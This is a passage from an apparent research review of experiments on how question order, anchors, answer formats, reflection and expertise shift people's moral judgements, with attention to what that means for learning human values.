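Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, tried to remove the emotion. They first repeated the standard experiment. As usual, order changed ratings of Switch (d = 0.60) but had no reliable effect on Push. They then replaced the push with a trapdoor that a bystander opens by remote control, dropping the victim onto the track. Order still affected the difference between people's ratings of the two cases, but the change in each case was too small to distinguish from chance.

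Mihailov and colleagues treat the trapdoor result as evidence against the emotional explanation, because an order effect appeared without any pushing. But the effect was weaker, as we would expect if emotion matters. They attribute this to people already seeing less difference between Switch and the trapdoor case, which leaves less room for their answers to change. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

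The teacup cases are more informative. In one, a toy train is about to break five cups, and someone can divert it to a side track where it will break one. In the other, someone can stop a toy truck from breaking the cups only by throwing one of them at it. These cases have the same causal structures as Switch and Push, but few people feel strongly about teacups.

When Mihailov and colleagues asked 311 people whether one cup should be broken to save five, the order of the questions changed both answers. People approved less of diverting the train after reading about throwing a cup (d = 0.45), and they approved more of throwing a cup after reading about diverting the train (d = 0.27). The emotional explanation does not easily account for these results, since there was hardly any emotion to carry over. The causal theory does not easily account for them either, because it predicts that only the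 answer about diverting the train should change.

Mihailov and colleagues call the two-way effect a puzzle. They suggest that causal paths may matter less when the things at risk have no rights, and that the first answer may anchor the next. A simpler explanation is that people want to be consistent. If they do not feel strongly about either way of breaking a cup, they can adjust whichever answer comes second. Nobody has yet replicated the effect.

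No single explanation fits all of these results. A wish to be consistent fits the teacups, and the causal theory fits the reversed version of Push, but neither fits both. They may describe different parts of one process, in which people try to treat similar cases alike, the causal picture affects which cases seem similar, and the strength of people's feelings affects which answer they change. This combination would account for most of the findings, but researchers would need to test it with new cases, since it is easy to fit an explanation to known results.

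### Cases with little or no order effect

Question order hardly changes judgements of Push or of killing a healthy person to save five patients. Judgements of the reversed version of Push are similarly stable, even though most people approve of it, so stability does not depend on disapproval. Order also has little effect on pairs of cases that people already judge similarly.

Order effects can depend on the question asked as well as the case. When Mihailov and colleagues asked a separate group of 333 people whether breaking a cup violated a household rule against breaking teacups, the order made no detectable difference. With human victims, people were somewhat more likely to say that diverting the trolley broke a rule against killing if they had read Push first, but this result was borderline significant. Asking about rules may therefore reduce order effects in some cases, but the evidence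 is thin, and breaking a rule is not the same as doing wrong.

Agreement between people is a poor guide to which answers are stable. In the experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, nearly everyone approved of diverting the trolley (Switch) when asked about it first, but approval was 16 points lower when Push came first. Opinion about pushing the man was almost evenly divided, and it barely changed with the order. An AI that asked only about Switch and found 94% approval might conclude that the matter was settled, when at least one person in six would have answered differently after reading Push.

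## Do anchors, answer formats and mental distance change the answers?

In trolley experiments, people judge whether an action is acceptable. Other moral questions call for an amount, such as how long a prison sentence should be or how much a government should spend to save a life. A number that people have just seen can affect the amount they give.

### Coherent arbitrariness

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student treated the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. A random draw decided whether one of these answers would lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

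The digits had nothing to do with the products, but students with higher digits offered much more:

| Students' last two digits | Keyboard | Trackball | Keyboard price ÷ trackball price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $16.09 | $8.64 | 1.9 |
| Second fifth | $26.82 | $11.82 | 2.3 |
| Middle fifth | $29.27 | $13.45 | 2.2 |
| Fourth fifth | $34.55 | $21.18 | 1.6 |
| Highest fifth | $55.64 | $26.18 | 2.1 |

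Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so the figures are rough. But the average value students put on the keyboard more than tripled from the lowest fifth to the highest, while every group valued it at roughly twice as much as the trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. An arbitrary number sets the general level of people's valuations, but the valuations stay in a sensible order relative to each other.

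Their explanation is that people have a range of acceptable prices in mind rather than an exact price. Suppose a shopper would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. A price of $25 falls within both ranges, so she could reasonably accept or refuse either bottle. If she accepts the ordinary bottle at $25, she has to value the rare one at more than $25 to be consistent. Her later answers therefore depend on a first answer that could have gone the other way, even though they look like reports of a stored preference.

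The students might not have known what the products were worth, so Ariely and colleagues also tested an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. After the 132 participants had heard it, the researchers asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave a third group no figure. Everyone then stated the payment they would need to listen to noises of different lengths. The average was 40 cents after the low figure, 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents with no figure. People in every group asked for more money for longer noises, and the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

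The first number also continued to affect people's answers. In a later experiment, people heard three different noises. Some saw the figures 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and others saw them in reverse. By the third noise everyone had seen the same three figures, but those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, compared with 63 cents for those who had started with 90. The first figure therefore mattered more than the most recent one. The session lasted only about 25 minutes, so the experiment does not show whether an anchor's effect lasts for days.

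These results make it harder to check a person's values by looking for consistency. Someone whose recommended sentences rise steadily with the seriousness of the crime may not have a settled view of punishment. A different number at the start might have made all their sentences higher or lower, but just as consistent.

In Armstrong's notation, anchors seem to affect the size of J(A, B), the strength of a preference, more than its sign. In another of the noise experiments, 90 students ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The anchor had changed the payment they demanded, but it had no detectable effect on the ranking. This is a reason to ask people to compare things instead of pricing them. But comparisons alone do not give the strength of a preference, which a method needs to combine conflicting preferences.

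In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which people sometimes had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

### How well has anchoring replicated?

Anchoring in general is very well supported. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the difference between answers given after high and low anchors at 0.825 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d. If half of the people who saw a low number answered above some figure, about 80% of those who saw a high number would too. The estimate remained large after corrections for publication bias.

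Anchoring is weaker, and sometimes absent, when the number is random or measures something different from the answer. Random numbers test anchoring most cleanly, because an ordinary number can carry information. Someone asked whether a crime deserves more than ten years in prison may reasonably infer that ten years is a normal sentence, and part of the usual anchoring effect may come from such inferences. An AI writing moral questions would rarely choose its numbers at random, so its questions could have the larger effect.

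For prices, the evidence is more mixed. Maniadis reports a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept to give it up in *Anchoring in economics*. The overall effect was moderate and smaller than in the early studies. It was again larger when the anchor was not random. At least one large experiment found no effect when a transparently random price preceded a question about a bottle of wine. But Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) combined earlier data with new replications in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* and found that anchoring on willingness to pay was generally robust. The threefold differences among the business students are probably much larger than a typical effect.

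It is unclear whether paying people for accurate answers reduces anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links incentives to smaller effects, but Maniadis found no noticeable difference. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the larger meta-analysis, describes a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people that also found no noticeable difference. Studies using moral hypotheticals rarely reward accuracy anyway, since the questions usually have no agreed answer.

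### Paying for public goods

Economists use hypothetical questions to estimate how much people value things that nobody sells, such as a clean lake or the survival of a rare species. They often ask each person a single yes/no question, such as "Would you pay $100 towards protecting the lake?" They vary the amount between people and estimate the average valuation from the share who say yes to each amount.

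Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998), in *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, found that asking people whether they would pay a stated amount, yes or no, led to higher estimates than asking them to name an amount themselves. A person who finds anything from $20 to $150 acceptable might name $60 if asked openly, but agree to $100 if the question mentions it. When enough people do this, the yes/no survey produces a higher average.

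Another possible explanation is that people say yes strategically, because they want the project to go ahead and do not expect to pay. But Green and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked people to estimate facts, where that motive does not apply, so they concluded that anchoring was the more likely cause. Their evidence is more relevant to brief moral hypotheticals than the keyboard prices are, because people have little experience of paying for a public good, the answer partly concerns other people's interests, and a yes-or-no question looks harmless even though it can contain an anchor.

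### Forced choices in the Moral Machine

The permitted answers can affect responses as much as a number in the question. The Moral Machine website asked people how a self-driving car should behave when it could not avoid killing someone. In one case, the car would kill a child if it stayed on course and a woman if it swerved. Visitors had to choose one of the two outcomes. The site collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people, according to *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025).

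Many cases differed in several ways at once, so the researchers estimated statistically how much each feature affected the choices. People tended to spare larger groups and younger people. They also showed some preference for women, fit people and people of high social status.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the answer format had made people seem to want unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in Britain and the United States how engineers should program self-driving cars. One group had to choose which of two kinds of people to save, and the other could also choose to treat both equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of the first group chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

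These two results are consistent. Someone may think that a car should ignore gender, and still choose to save women if the only alternative is to save men. The second group had an extra option, whereas both versions of the disease problem offered the same choices. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the forced choices as evidence that people want cars to favour women. Building values only from pairs of options could lead to this mistake on a large scale, since even millions more forced choices would not reveal that people want cars to ignore gender.

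The Moral Machine team disputed how much the new format had shown. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the first two options were worded in terms of killing, while the third was worded only in terms of treating lives equally. This difference is valence framing within the list of answers. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse.

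Bigman and Gray had already run a second study in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Most people still chose this option when the people at risk differed in gender, fitness or status. But Awad and colleagues note that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. When the choice was between people who obeyed the law and people who broke it, 53.1% now preferred to spare the law-abiding.

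Paulo and colleagues later made the third option more specific, because "equal" treatment does not determine what a car should do when it must hit somebody. They tested three rules, under which the car would stay on course whoever was in the way, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Each of the 102 participants answered questions with all three rules. The share choosing the impartial option was 76% when it meant staying on course, 67% for choosing at random and 61% for alternating.

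Age was much more sensitive to these changes than gender:

| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features when deciding whom to kill (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a stated impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples also differed, and the last one was small, so wording may not explain the whole decline. In every version most answers favored impartiality on gender, but the majority view on age reversed. An AI that saw only the first row might conclude that the public is firmly committed to ignoring age, whereas if it saw only the last row, it might conclude that people prefer to save the young.

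Awad and colleagues also used a third format. After judging the crash cases, Moral Machine visitors could set a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning that the car should ignore it. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common setting for gender and fitness, but not for age. The slider settings also showed preferences for saving more people, younger people and pedestrians who crossed legally. Social status was the one clear discrepancy, since people favoured high-status victims in the crash cases but equality on the sliders.

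Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have acted as an anchor. Nearly everyone moved at least one slider, but only about a third of users moved the slider for one of the features. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at the sliders people had moved. This is reassuring, though a person who moves a slider may still stop too close to where it started.

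### Judging options singly or side by side

A preference can also reverse when people see two options together instead of one at a time. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment by Hsee and others about two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately rated the first higher, but people who compared them side by side preferred the second.

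The usual explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot for one politician to bring, but everyone understands that a drunk-driving conviction is bad. The conviction therefore matters most when people see only one candidate. When they see both job figures, they can tell that 5,000 is much better than 1,000, and the difference outweighs the conviction.

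Comparing two options gives people more information, and for the number of jobs that seems a good reason to trust the comparison more. But comparison can also make people attend to a difference they would never otherwise notice or care about, so it does not always improve a judgement. Armstrong's scheme doesn't settle whether people should judge the options together or separately, because the short question that prompts a comparison could describe both options or only one. Asking only about the first candidate's merits would favour her, while asking which of the two is better would favour her rival.

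### Near and distant wrongs

According to construal level theory, people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones. Someone invited to a wedding next year may think about love and celebration, but the day before the wedding they may think about what to wear and how to get there. "Distant" can mean far away in time or space, unlikely, or involving people unlike oneself.

In 2008, Eyal, Liberman and Trope applied this idea to morality. They claimed that people judge a wrong more harshly when it is distant, because they think more about the principle it violates and less about the circumstances that might excuse it. If so, setting the same act in the future or in another country could make people's answers harsher. But Gong and Medin reported a contrary result in 2012, and a replication by Žeželj and Jokić in 2014 partly supported the claim and partly contradicted it.

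Much larger experiments have since cast doubt on the theory behind the claim. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested whether distance makes people think abstractly. Their 78 laboratories collected data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, following a plan registered in advance. Each participant read a near or distant version of a situation and then chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of everyday actions. For example, locking a door can be described as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house.

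| Kind of distance | Original effect (d) | New effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | No original study | 0.03 |
| Social distance | No original study | −0.27 |

The theory predicts positive effects, but only the effect of time was positive and distinguishable from zero. It would shift an even split to about 53–47. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect, but the abstract and concrete descriptions also differed in how positive they sounded. When Calderon and colleagues allowed for this, the effect disappeared. In a separate project, researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen construal studies with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

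Defenders of the theory object that the samples in the 27-country project included many inattentive participants. Inattention would weaken any effect, but it would have to be very widespread to reduce an effect of 0.92 to 0.08. A more important limitation is that Calderon and colleagues did not ask for moral judgements, so distance could still make people harsher even if it doesn't make them think more abstractly. But on present evidence, we can't confidently predict which way a change of distance would push a moral answer.

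The replications call into question mental distance, one supposedly simple way of changing how people picture a case. They don't show that the picture itself is unimportant. The causal explanation of the trolley results also concerns how people picture a case, and it does not rely on distance.

### Incidental disgust

Psychologists once had similar hopes for disgust. Many studies suggested that people condemn wrongdoing more severely when they feel disgusted for an unrelated reason, such as a bad smell or an unpleasant taste. If the effect were strong, two people could read the same questions in the same order and answer differently because one of them was in a worse-smelling room.

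*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* combines 50 published and unpublished studies in which experimenters caused disgust before or during a moral judgement. The average effect was d = 0.11, which would shift an even split in answers to about 54–46. The effect was strongest when tastes or smells caused the disgust. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average to −0.01. Many of the experiments had flaws that could have inflated the result, so 0.11 is best read as an upper limit.

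Correcting for publication bias can shrink an estimate too much, as it probably does for the disease problem, but the estimated effect of disgust was small even before correction, and several direct replications had already failed. Someone designing moral questions has much better reason to worry about the numbers and answer options than about disgust caused by a smell in the room.

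## Do repetition, reflection or expertise steady the answers?

Researchers have tested whether framing and question-order effects weaken when people answer the same question again, have longer to think, or are experts. Most of these tests used questions about who should live and who should die.

### The kidney studies

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured response instability, which is how often a person answers the same question differently on different occasions. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In one study, the patients could differ in the decades of life they would gain, their child dependents, their drinking before the diagnosis and their past crimes. In the other, they could differ in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working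 hours and obesity.

Each session contained 60 choices, and participants could complete ten sessions in two weeks. Six of the choices came up in every session, and in the second study they came up twice per session. Boerstler and colleagues designed three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial. They also varied the patients' positions and the order of the features, so that people would be less likely to recognise a case. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but the results come from the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

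A person's stability on a case is the share of their answers that match the choice they made more often. It is 100% if they always chose the same patient and 50% if they chose each patient equally often.

| Cases | Average stability, first study | Average stability, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to be easy | 99.0%, 99.5%, 99.0% | 99.0%, 99.6%, 99.4% |
| Meant to be controversial | 95.3%, 93.9%, 89.7% | 85.8%, 86.4%, 87.9% |

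Two of the supposedly controversial cases in the first study turned out not to divide people much. In the four cases that did, 10–14% of answers departed from the person's usual choice. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%, which is higher than the figures for the individual cases.)

These percentages understate how often two answers conflict. If someone makes their usual choice a share s of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ with a probability of about 2s(1 − s), which is 24% for someone with a stability of 86%. The average across the second study's participants is somewhat lower because some people never changed their answer, but two answers to a controversial case would still have conflicted about one time in five. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

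Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the controversial cases in the second study, people took longer on average over answers that departed from their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds) than over the rest (9 to 10 seconds). Leaving out the quickest answers did not make the remaining ones noticeably more stable.

Difficulty explains more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight w each person gave to each feature, and used the weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were in that person's view:

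gap = |Σ w × (patient A's value − patient B's value)|,

where the sum runs over all the features. People with a smaller gap on a controversial case changed their answers more often (a correlation of 0.43). Some of them may simply have been indifferent. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday without having changed their mind about anything. But a method for learning values can't just discard these close calls, because they reveal the most about how someone trades one feature against another.

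Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each session and used it to predict the person's choice between every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This comparison unfairly makes people look almost as different from themselves as from strangers, because the models of different people used all their sessions, whereas each single-session model was trained on only about 60 answers. Even when the answers came from a simulated person who followed fixed rules perfectly, single-session models agreed on only 89% of pairs.

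### Changed answers and changed minds

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version of the kidney experiment, with eight features. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Depending on the case, 6% to 20% of answers departed from the person's usual choice, and the close calls were again the least stable. The researchers estimated each person's weights only from the questions that were not repeated, whereas Boerstler and colleagues had included the repeated answers. This makes the link between difficulty and instability more convincing.

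Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise because it is related to how hard people found the case, how many features they used and how long they took. But random error would also affect close calls most, just as an inaccurate kitchen scale rarely puts two parcels in the wrong order unless they weigh almost the same.

Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of real change in the models they fitted to each session. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people also came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they cared about, or tired and looking for a shortcut. The researchers think an AI should generally follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but they admit that choices alone do not show which has happened.

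The trolley problem and similar cases give comparable results. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale, then again six to eight days later. The dilemmas came in the same order both times, and only the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. More than half of the participants reversed at least one judgement.

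Reversals were most common in a case about diverting poisonous gas (20%) and less common for pushing a man off a footbridge (10%) and killing a patient to use his organs (8%). Order effects follow a similar pattern, perhaps because people have weaker views about diverting threats, so both chance and context can change their answers more easily.

Most of the reversals do not look like reasoned changes of mind. If people had changed their answers for a good reason, the new answers should usually have lasted, but when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of the participants a third time, those who had already reversed a judgement were more likely to reverse again. Only 16% of people said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals.

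In his master's thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), an earlier report on the same project, Rehren found that judgements about dilemmas were about as unstable as judgements about the general statements in two standard morality questionnaires. He had expected the dilemma judgements to be unusually unstable, since dilemmas are meant to be hard. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also consider whether people's real moral judgements are steadier than their survey answers, but this would not help anyone who had only the survey answers.

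### Noise and slant

Repeating a question deals with some errors and not others. Suppose that a person's rating on one occasion is

rating = v + s + e,

where v is the average rating they would give across all the question versions, s is the shift due to the version in use, and e is a random error that averages zero. The shift s can be called the slant of that version. The random error is noise. (The average v is only a reference point here, and need not be the right answer.)

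If the researcher asks the same version n times and averages the ratings, the noise shrinks. When the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. But s is the same every time, so averaging does nothing to it. The typical distance between the average rating and v is therefore

√(s² + σ²/n).

The table assumes a slant of half a point and a standard deviation of one point for a single answer.

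| Times asked | Remaining noise | Slant | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The first few repetitions help a lot, but after about 25, nearly all the remaining error is slant. The average would barely move by then, so someone who judged the answers only by its stability would be overconfident. In practice, repetition also helps less than the formula suggests if people remember their earlier answers or answer several times in the same mood.

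With yes-or-no questions, repetition can even make the effect of wording worse, because it removes random variation that partly hides the effect. Repetition works well for someone who chooses the same kidney patient 86% of the time, since the majority of five independent answers will favour that patient about 98% of the time. But suppose someone says yes 60% of the time to one wording and 40% of the time to another. If a researcher asks once, the wording makes a difference of 20 percentage points. If the researcher asks 25 times, the majority answer will be yes about 85% of the time with one wording and 15% with the other, a difference of about 69 points.

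This kind of noise also matters when researchers show the same people both wordings, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021). In their stability study, about one judgement in seven reversed within a week without any change of wording.

### A minute or two of reflection

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether stopping to think reduces framing and order effects. They studied 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two trolley cases and then two cases like the disease problem. The trolley cases were Switch and either Push or a version called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim.

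Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before each question and were told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and how they might respond to "different variants of the scenario or different ways of describing the case". The last instruction almost hinted at what the experiment was testing. These participants took the instructions seriously, spending a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds in the other group.

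Reflection changed some answers. People who reflected were less likely to give both trolley cases the same rating (39%, compared with 54% of the others), and they judged Push and Drop more harshly. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced the effect of order. Among all participants, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, 46% did when Switch came first, and 70% did when Drop came first.

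Reflection did not detectably reduce the framing effect either, but the experiment could reliably detect only a large reduction. The published power calculation implies that Schwitzgebel and Cushman would almost certainly have noticed if reflection had cut the gap between the "saved" and "die" versions from about 46 points to 28. They could easily have missed a cut of 5 or 10 points. So reflection on this scale clearly doesn't remove the framing effect, but it might reduce it a little.

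Other experiments have tested whether thinking more changes people's verdicts on average. Greene's dual-process theory predicts that more thought makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies made careful thought harder, for example by giving people a pattern of dots to memorise, depriving them of sleep or limiting their time. Others encouraged it with instructions or a delay. The average effect was in the direction Greene's theory predicts, but too small to distinguish from chance.

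*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) reports that, in one of the larger experiments on time pressure, people chose the option that saved more lives in 48.6% of dilemmas when they had to hurry and in 45.3% when they had to wait.

Rehren's meta-analysis makes it less likely that answers to brief questions are misleading just because people give them quickly. If a little more time changed most people's verdicts in the same direction, the average verdict should have moved. But the meta-analysis does not test whether thinking makes people less sensitive to wording or order, since a framing effect could shrink while the average stayed the same. It also includes data from Schwitzgebel and Cushman, so the two sources are not independent.

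None of these experiments tested longer deliberation, such as a week of reading and arguing about a case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite other research in which people sometimes changed a moral belief after encountering a compelling counter-argument, so longer deliberation could have effects that 98 seconds of it did not have. But Armstrong's limit on the length of an exchange would rule out such deliberation.

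### Philosophers and familiar cases

Philosophers were as sensitive to framing as other academics in the 2015 experiment. In the first disease-type case they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% did when they mentioned lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of other academics. The gap was 47 points for philosophers and 40 for the others. If about equal numbers read each version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a gap about 3 points smaller among philosophers to one about 17 points larger. The experiment therefore suggests that philosophical training gives little or no protection against this effect.

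Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested whether order affected some groups of philosophers less. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on these issues before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise in them. Order effects were no smaller in any of these groups. Among the 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, especially as Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons.

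In the 2012 experiment, the order of the trolley cases affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, but in 2015 it made no detectable difference. In 2015, 59% of philosophers who read Switch first supported the doctrine, as did 62% of those who read it second. This weakens the worry that the order of two trolley questions could change what someone appears to believe about war or medicine. However, the experiments differed in that the 2015 one put the disease-type questions before the questions about principles, and half of its participants were told to reflect.

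The cases the philosophers read still had some influence on the principles they endorsed. They also said whether harming one person to help several is better or worse when the harm is face to face. Of those who had read Drop, 32% said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push.

### The dispute over expertise

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, argues that philosophers and non-philosophers do different mental tasks in experiments like the one in 2012. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years may well remember Switch, the usual verdicts and the arguments about them when reading Push. A similar order effect in both groups would therefore not show that philosophers lack skill.

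Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose famous cases because a philosopher who can guess which case is coming next should find it easier to resist the effect of order, particularly after being told to think about variants. Their choice makes sense for testing whether knowing the cases protects people from order effects. But an experiment on the trolley problem can't settle whether philosophers judge new cases better than other people do, and Rini's objection has more force on that question.

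Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from using intuitions better. Philosophers might have the same first reactions as anyone else but be better at recognising which ones to discard. The philosopher John Rawls wanted moral theories to rest on "considered judgments", which people hold with confidence and which stay the same over time, so a fleeting reaction to a trolley case would not qualify.

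The results for principles fit this defence reasonably well, because careful use of intuitions should show up in principles, and the order effect found on them in 2012 did not reappear. The results for stable opinions fit less well, because philosophers who said they had already made up their minds about the trolley problem were no less affected by order. Some philosophers apparently can't tell when they have reached a considered judgement, which Rini accepts would be a problem.

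Even if Rini is right about philosophers, her defence doesn't extend to values built from one-step hypotheticals. Rawls's early conditions would exclude nearly all the answers, since he wanted judgements about fairly easy cases likely to arise in ordinary life. In 1951 he excluded hypothetical cases, though he later dropped that rule.

There is some evidence that experts resist particular influences. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five effects. In one case, a version of the shark story that corresponds to Switch, participants rated whether a man should make a noise to divert the shark. The question described the result as either "the five swimmers being saved" or "the fisherman being killed". The wording clearly affected laypeople but had no statistically significant effect on philosophers. In a case modelled on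 the disease problem, wording affected both groups.

If an effect is significant in one group but not in the other, that is weak evidence that the groups differ. Across all five cases, the effect looked smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not significant. Schwitzgebel asked whether Horvath and Wiegmann had corrected for multiple comparisons. Wiegmann replied that they had not, and that the philosophers' advantage in the shark case would no longer be significant if they did. He said he would still bet that the advantage would replicate.

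Horvath and Wiegmann say that nobody could have predicted without experiments which effects philosophers would resist. Wiegmann had once expected them to resist the wording of the disease problem. Anyone who wanted to rely on expert answers would therefore need to test whether the experts resist the particular effect of concern, using the kind of question they will be asked.

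## Are answers that shift with framing mistaken?

A person's two different answers to a case conflict only if nothing relevant changed between them and the case has a single right answer for that person. So framing and order effects aren't necessarily errors, as optical illusions are, even though short reflection and philosophical training do little to remove them.

### The invariance principle

People who call framing effects irrational usually rely on the invariance principle, which holds that equivalent descriptions of a case should get the same answer. Tversky and Kahneman thought that rational choices should meet some elementary requirements of consistency, and many decision researchers regard invariance as one that is beyond dispute. The principle implies that anyone who favours the sure programme in the disease problem when the outcomes are described as lives saved should also favour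 it when they are described as deaths.

The same reasoning applies to judgments of right and wrong. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014; in print 2016), the review behind the 80% estimate discussed earlier, uses the example of an accent. Someone who judges it wrong to turn the trolley is committed to the same verdict if they hear the case in a Scottish accent, because accents have no bearing on right and wrong. Demaree-Cotton thinks wording and order are just as irrelevant. On this view, a person who would condemn turning the trolley after reading about "killing" and approve of it after reading about "saving" must be wrong in one of the two situations.

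McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that the principle depends on two hidden assumptions and that both often fail. The first is that the two descriptions give people the same relevant information. The second is that a rational person has complete preferences, meaning that for any two options they either prefer one or find them exactly equal.

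### What a choice of words reveals

Sher and McKenzie distinguish two kinds of equivalence in *Framing effects and rationality*. Descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is, as with "half full" and "half empty". They are information equivalent if a listener would learn the same things from either one. Speakers don't choose their words at random, so logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information.

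In one of their experiments, people rolled a die six times and described the result. The die had either one black side and five white, or five black and one white. All the dice were secretly weighted, some towards the minority colour and the rest towards the majority, so that either type could produce an unusual result. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of people described the result in terms of black if only one side was black, but only 36% did if five sides were. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

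A listener can use this habit. Suppose she thinks at first that the two types of die are equally likely. If she hears that black came up three times out of six, the probability that the die has only one black side is

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70.

If she hears that white came up three times out of six, the probability is

0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64) ≈ 0.21.

The two reports are logically equivalent, but she should draw different conclusions from them.

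Listeners seem to pick up such information. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put a "half-full" or a "half-empty" cup on a marked square. People who heard "half-empty" more often chose the glass that had started full. Similarly, a patient whose doctor says that 80% of people survive a treatment, rather than that 20% die, has some reason to think the treatment compares well with the alternatives.

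This is a good defence of many framing effects in medicine and shopping, but it is less useful for moral hypotheticals. The writer of a trolley case states all the facts, so the reader has little to infer about them but might infer the writer's attitude. Sher and McKenzie found that people were more likely to describe a research team by its successes when they had read that the team was impressive, even though a poor team had the same success rate. Similarly, someone who calls turning the switch "killing" may well disapprove of it. Taking another person's moral opinion as advice can be reasonable, but the answer then partly reflects the writer's opinion.

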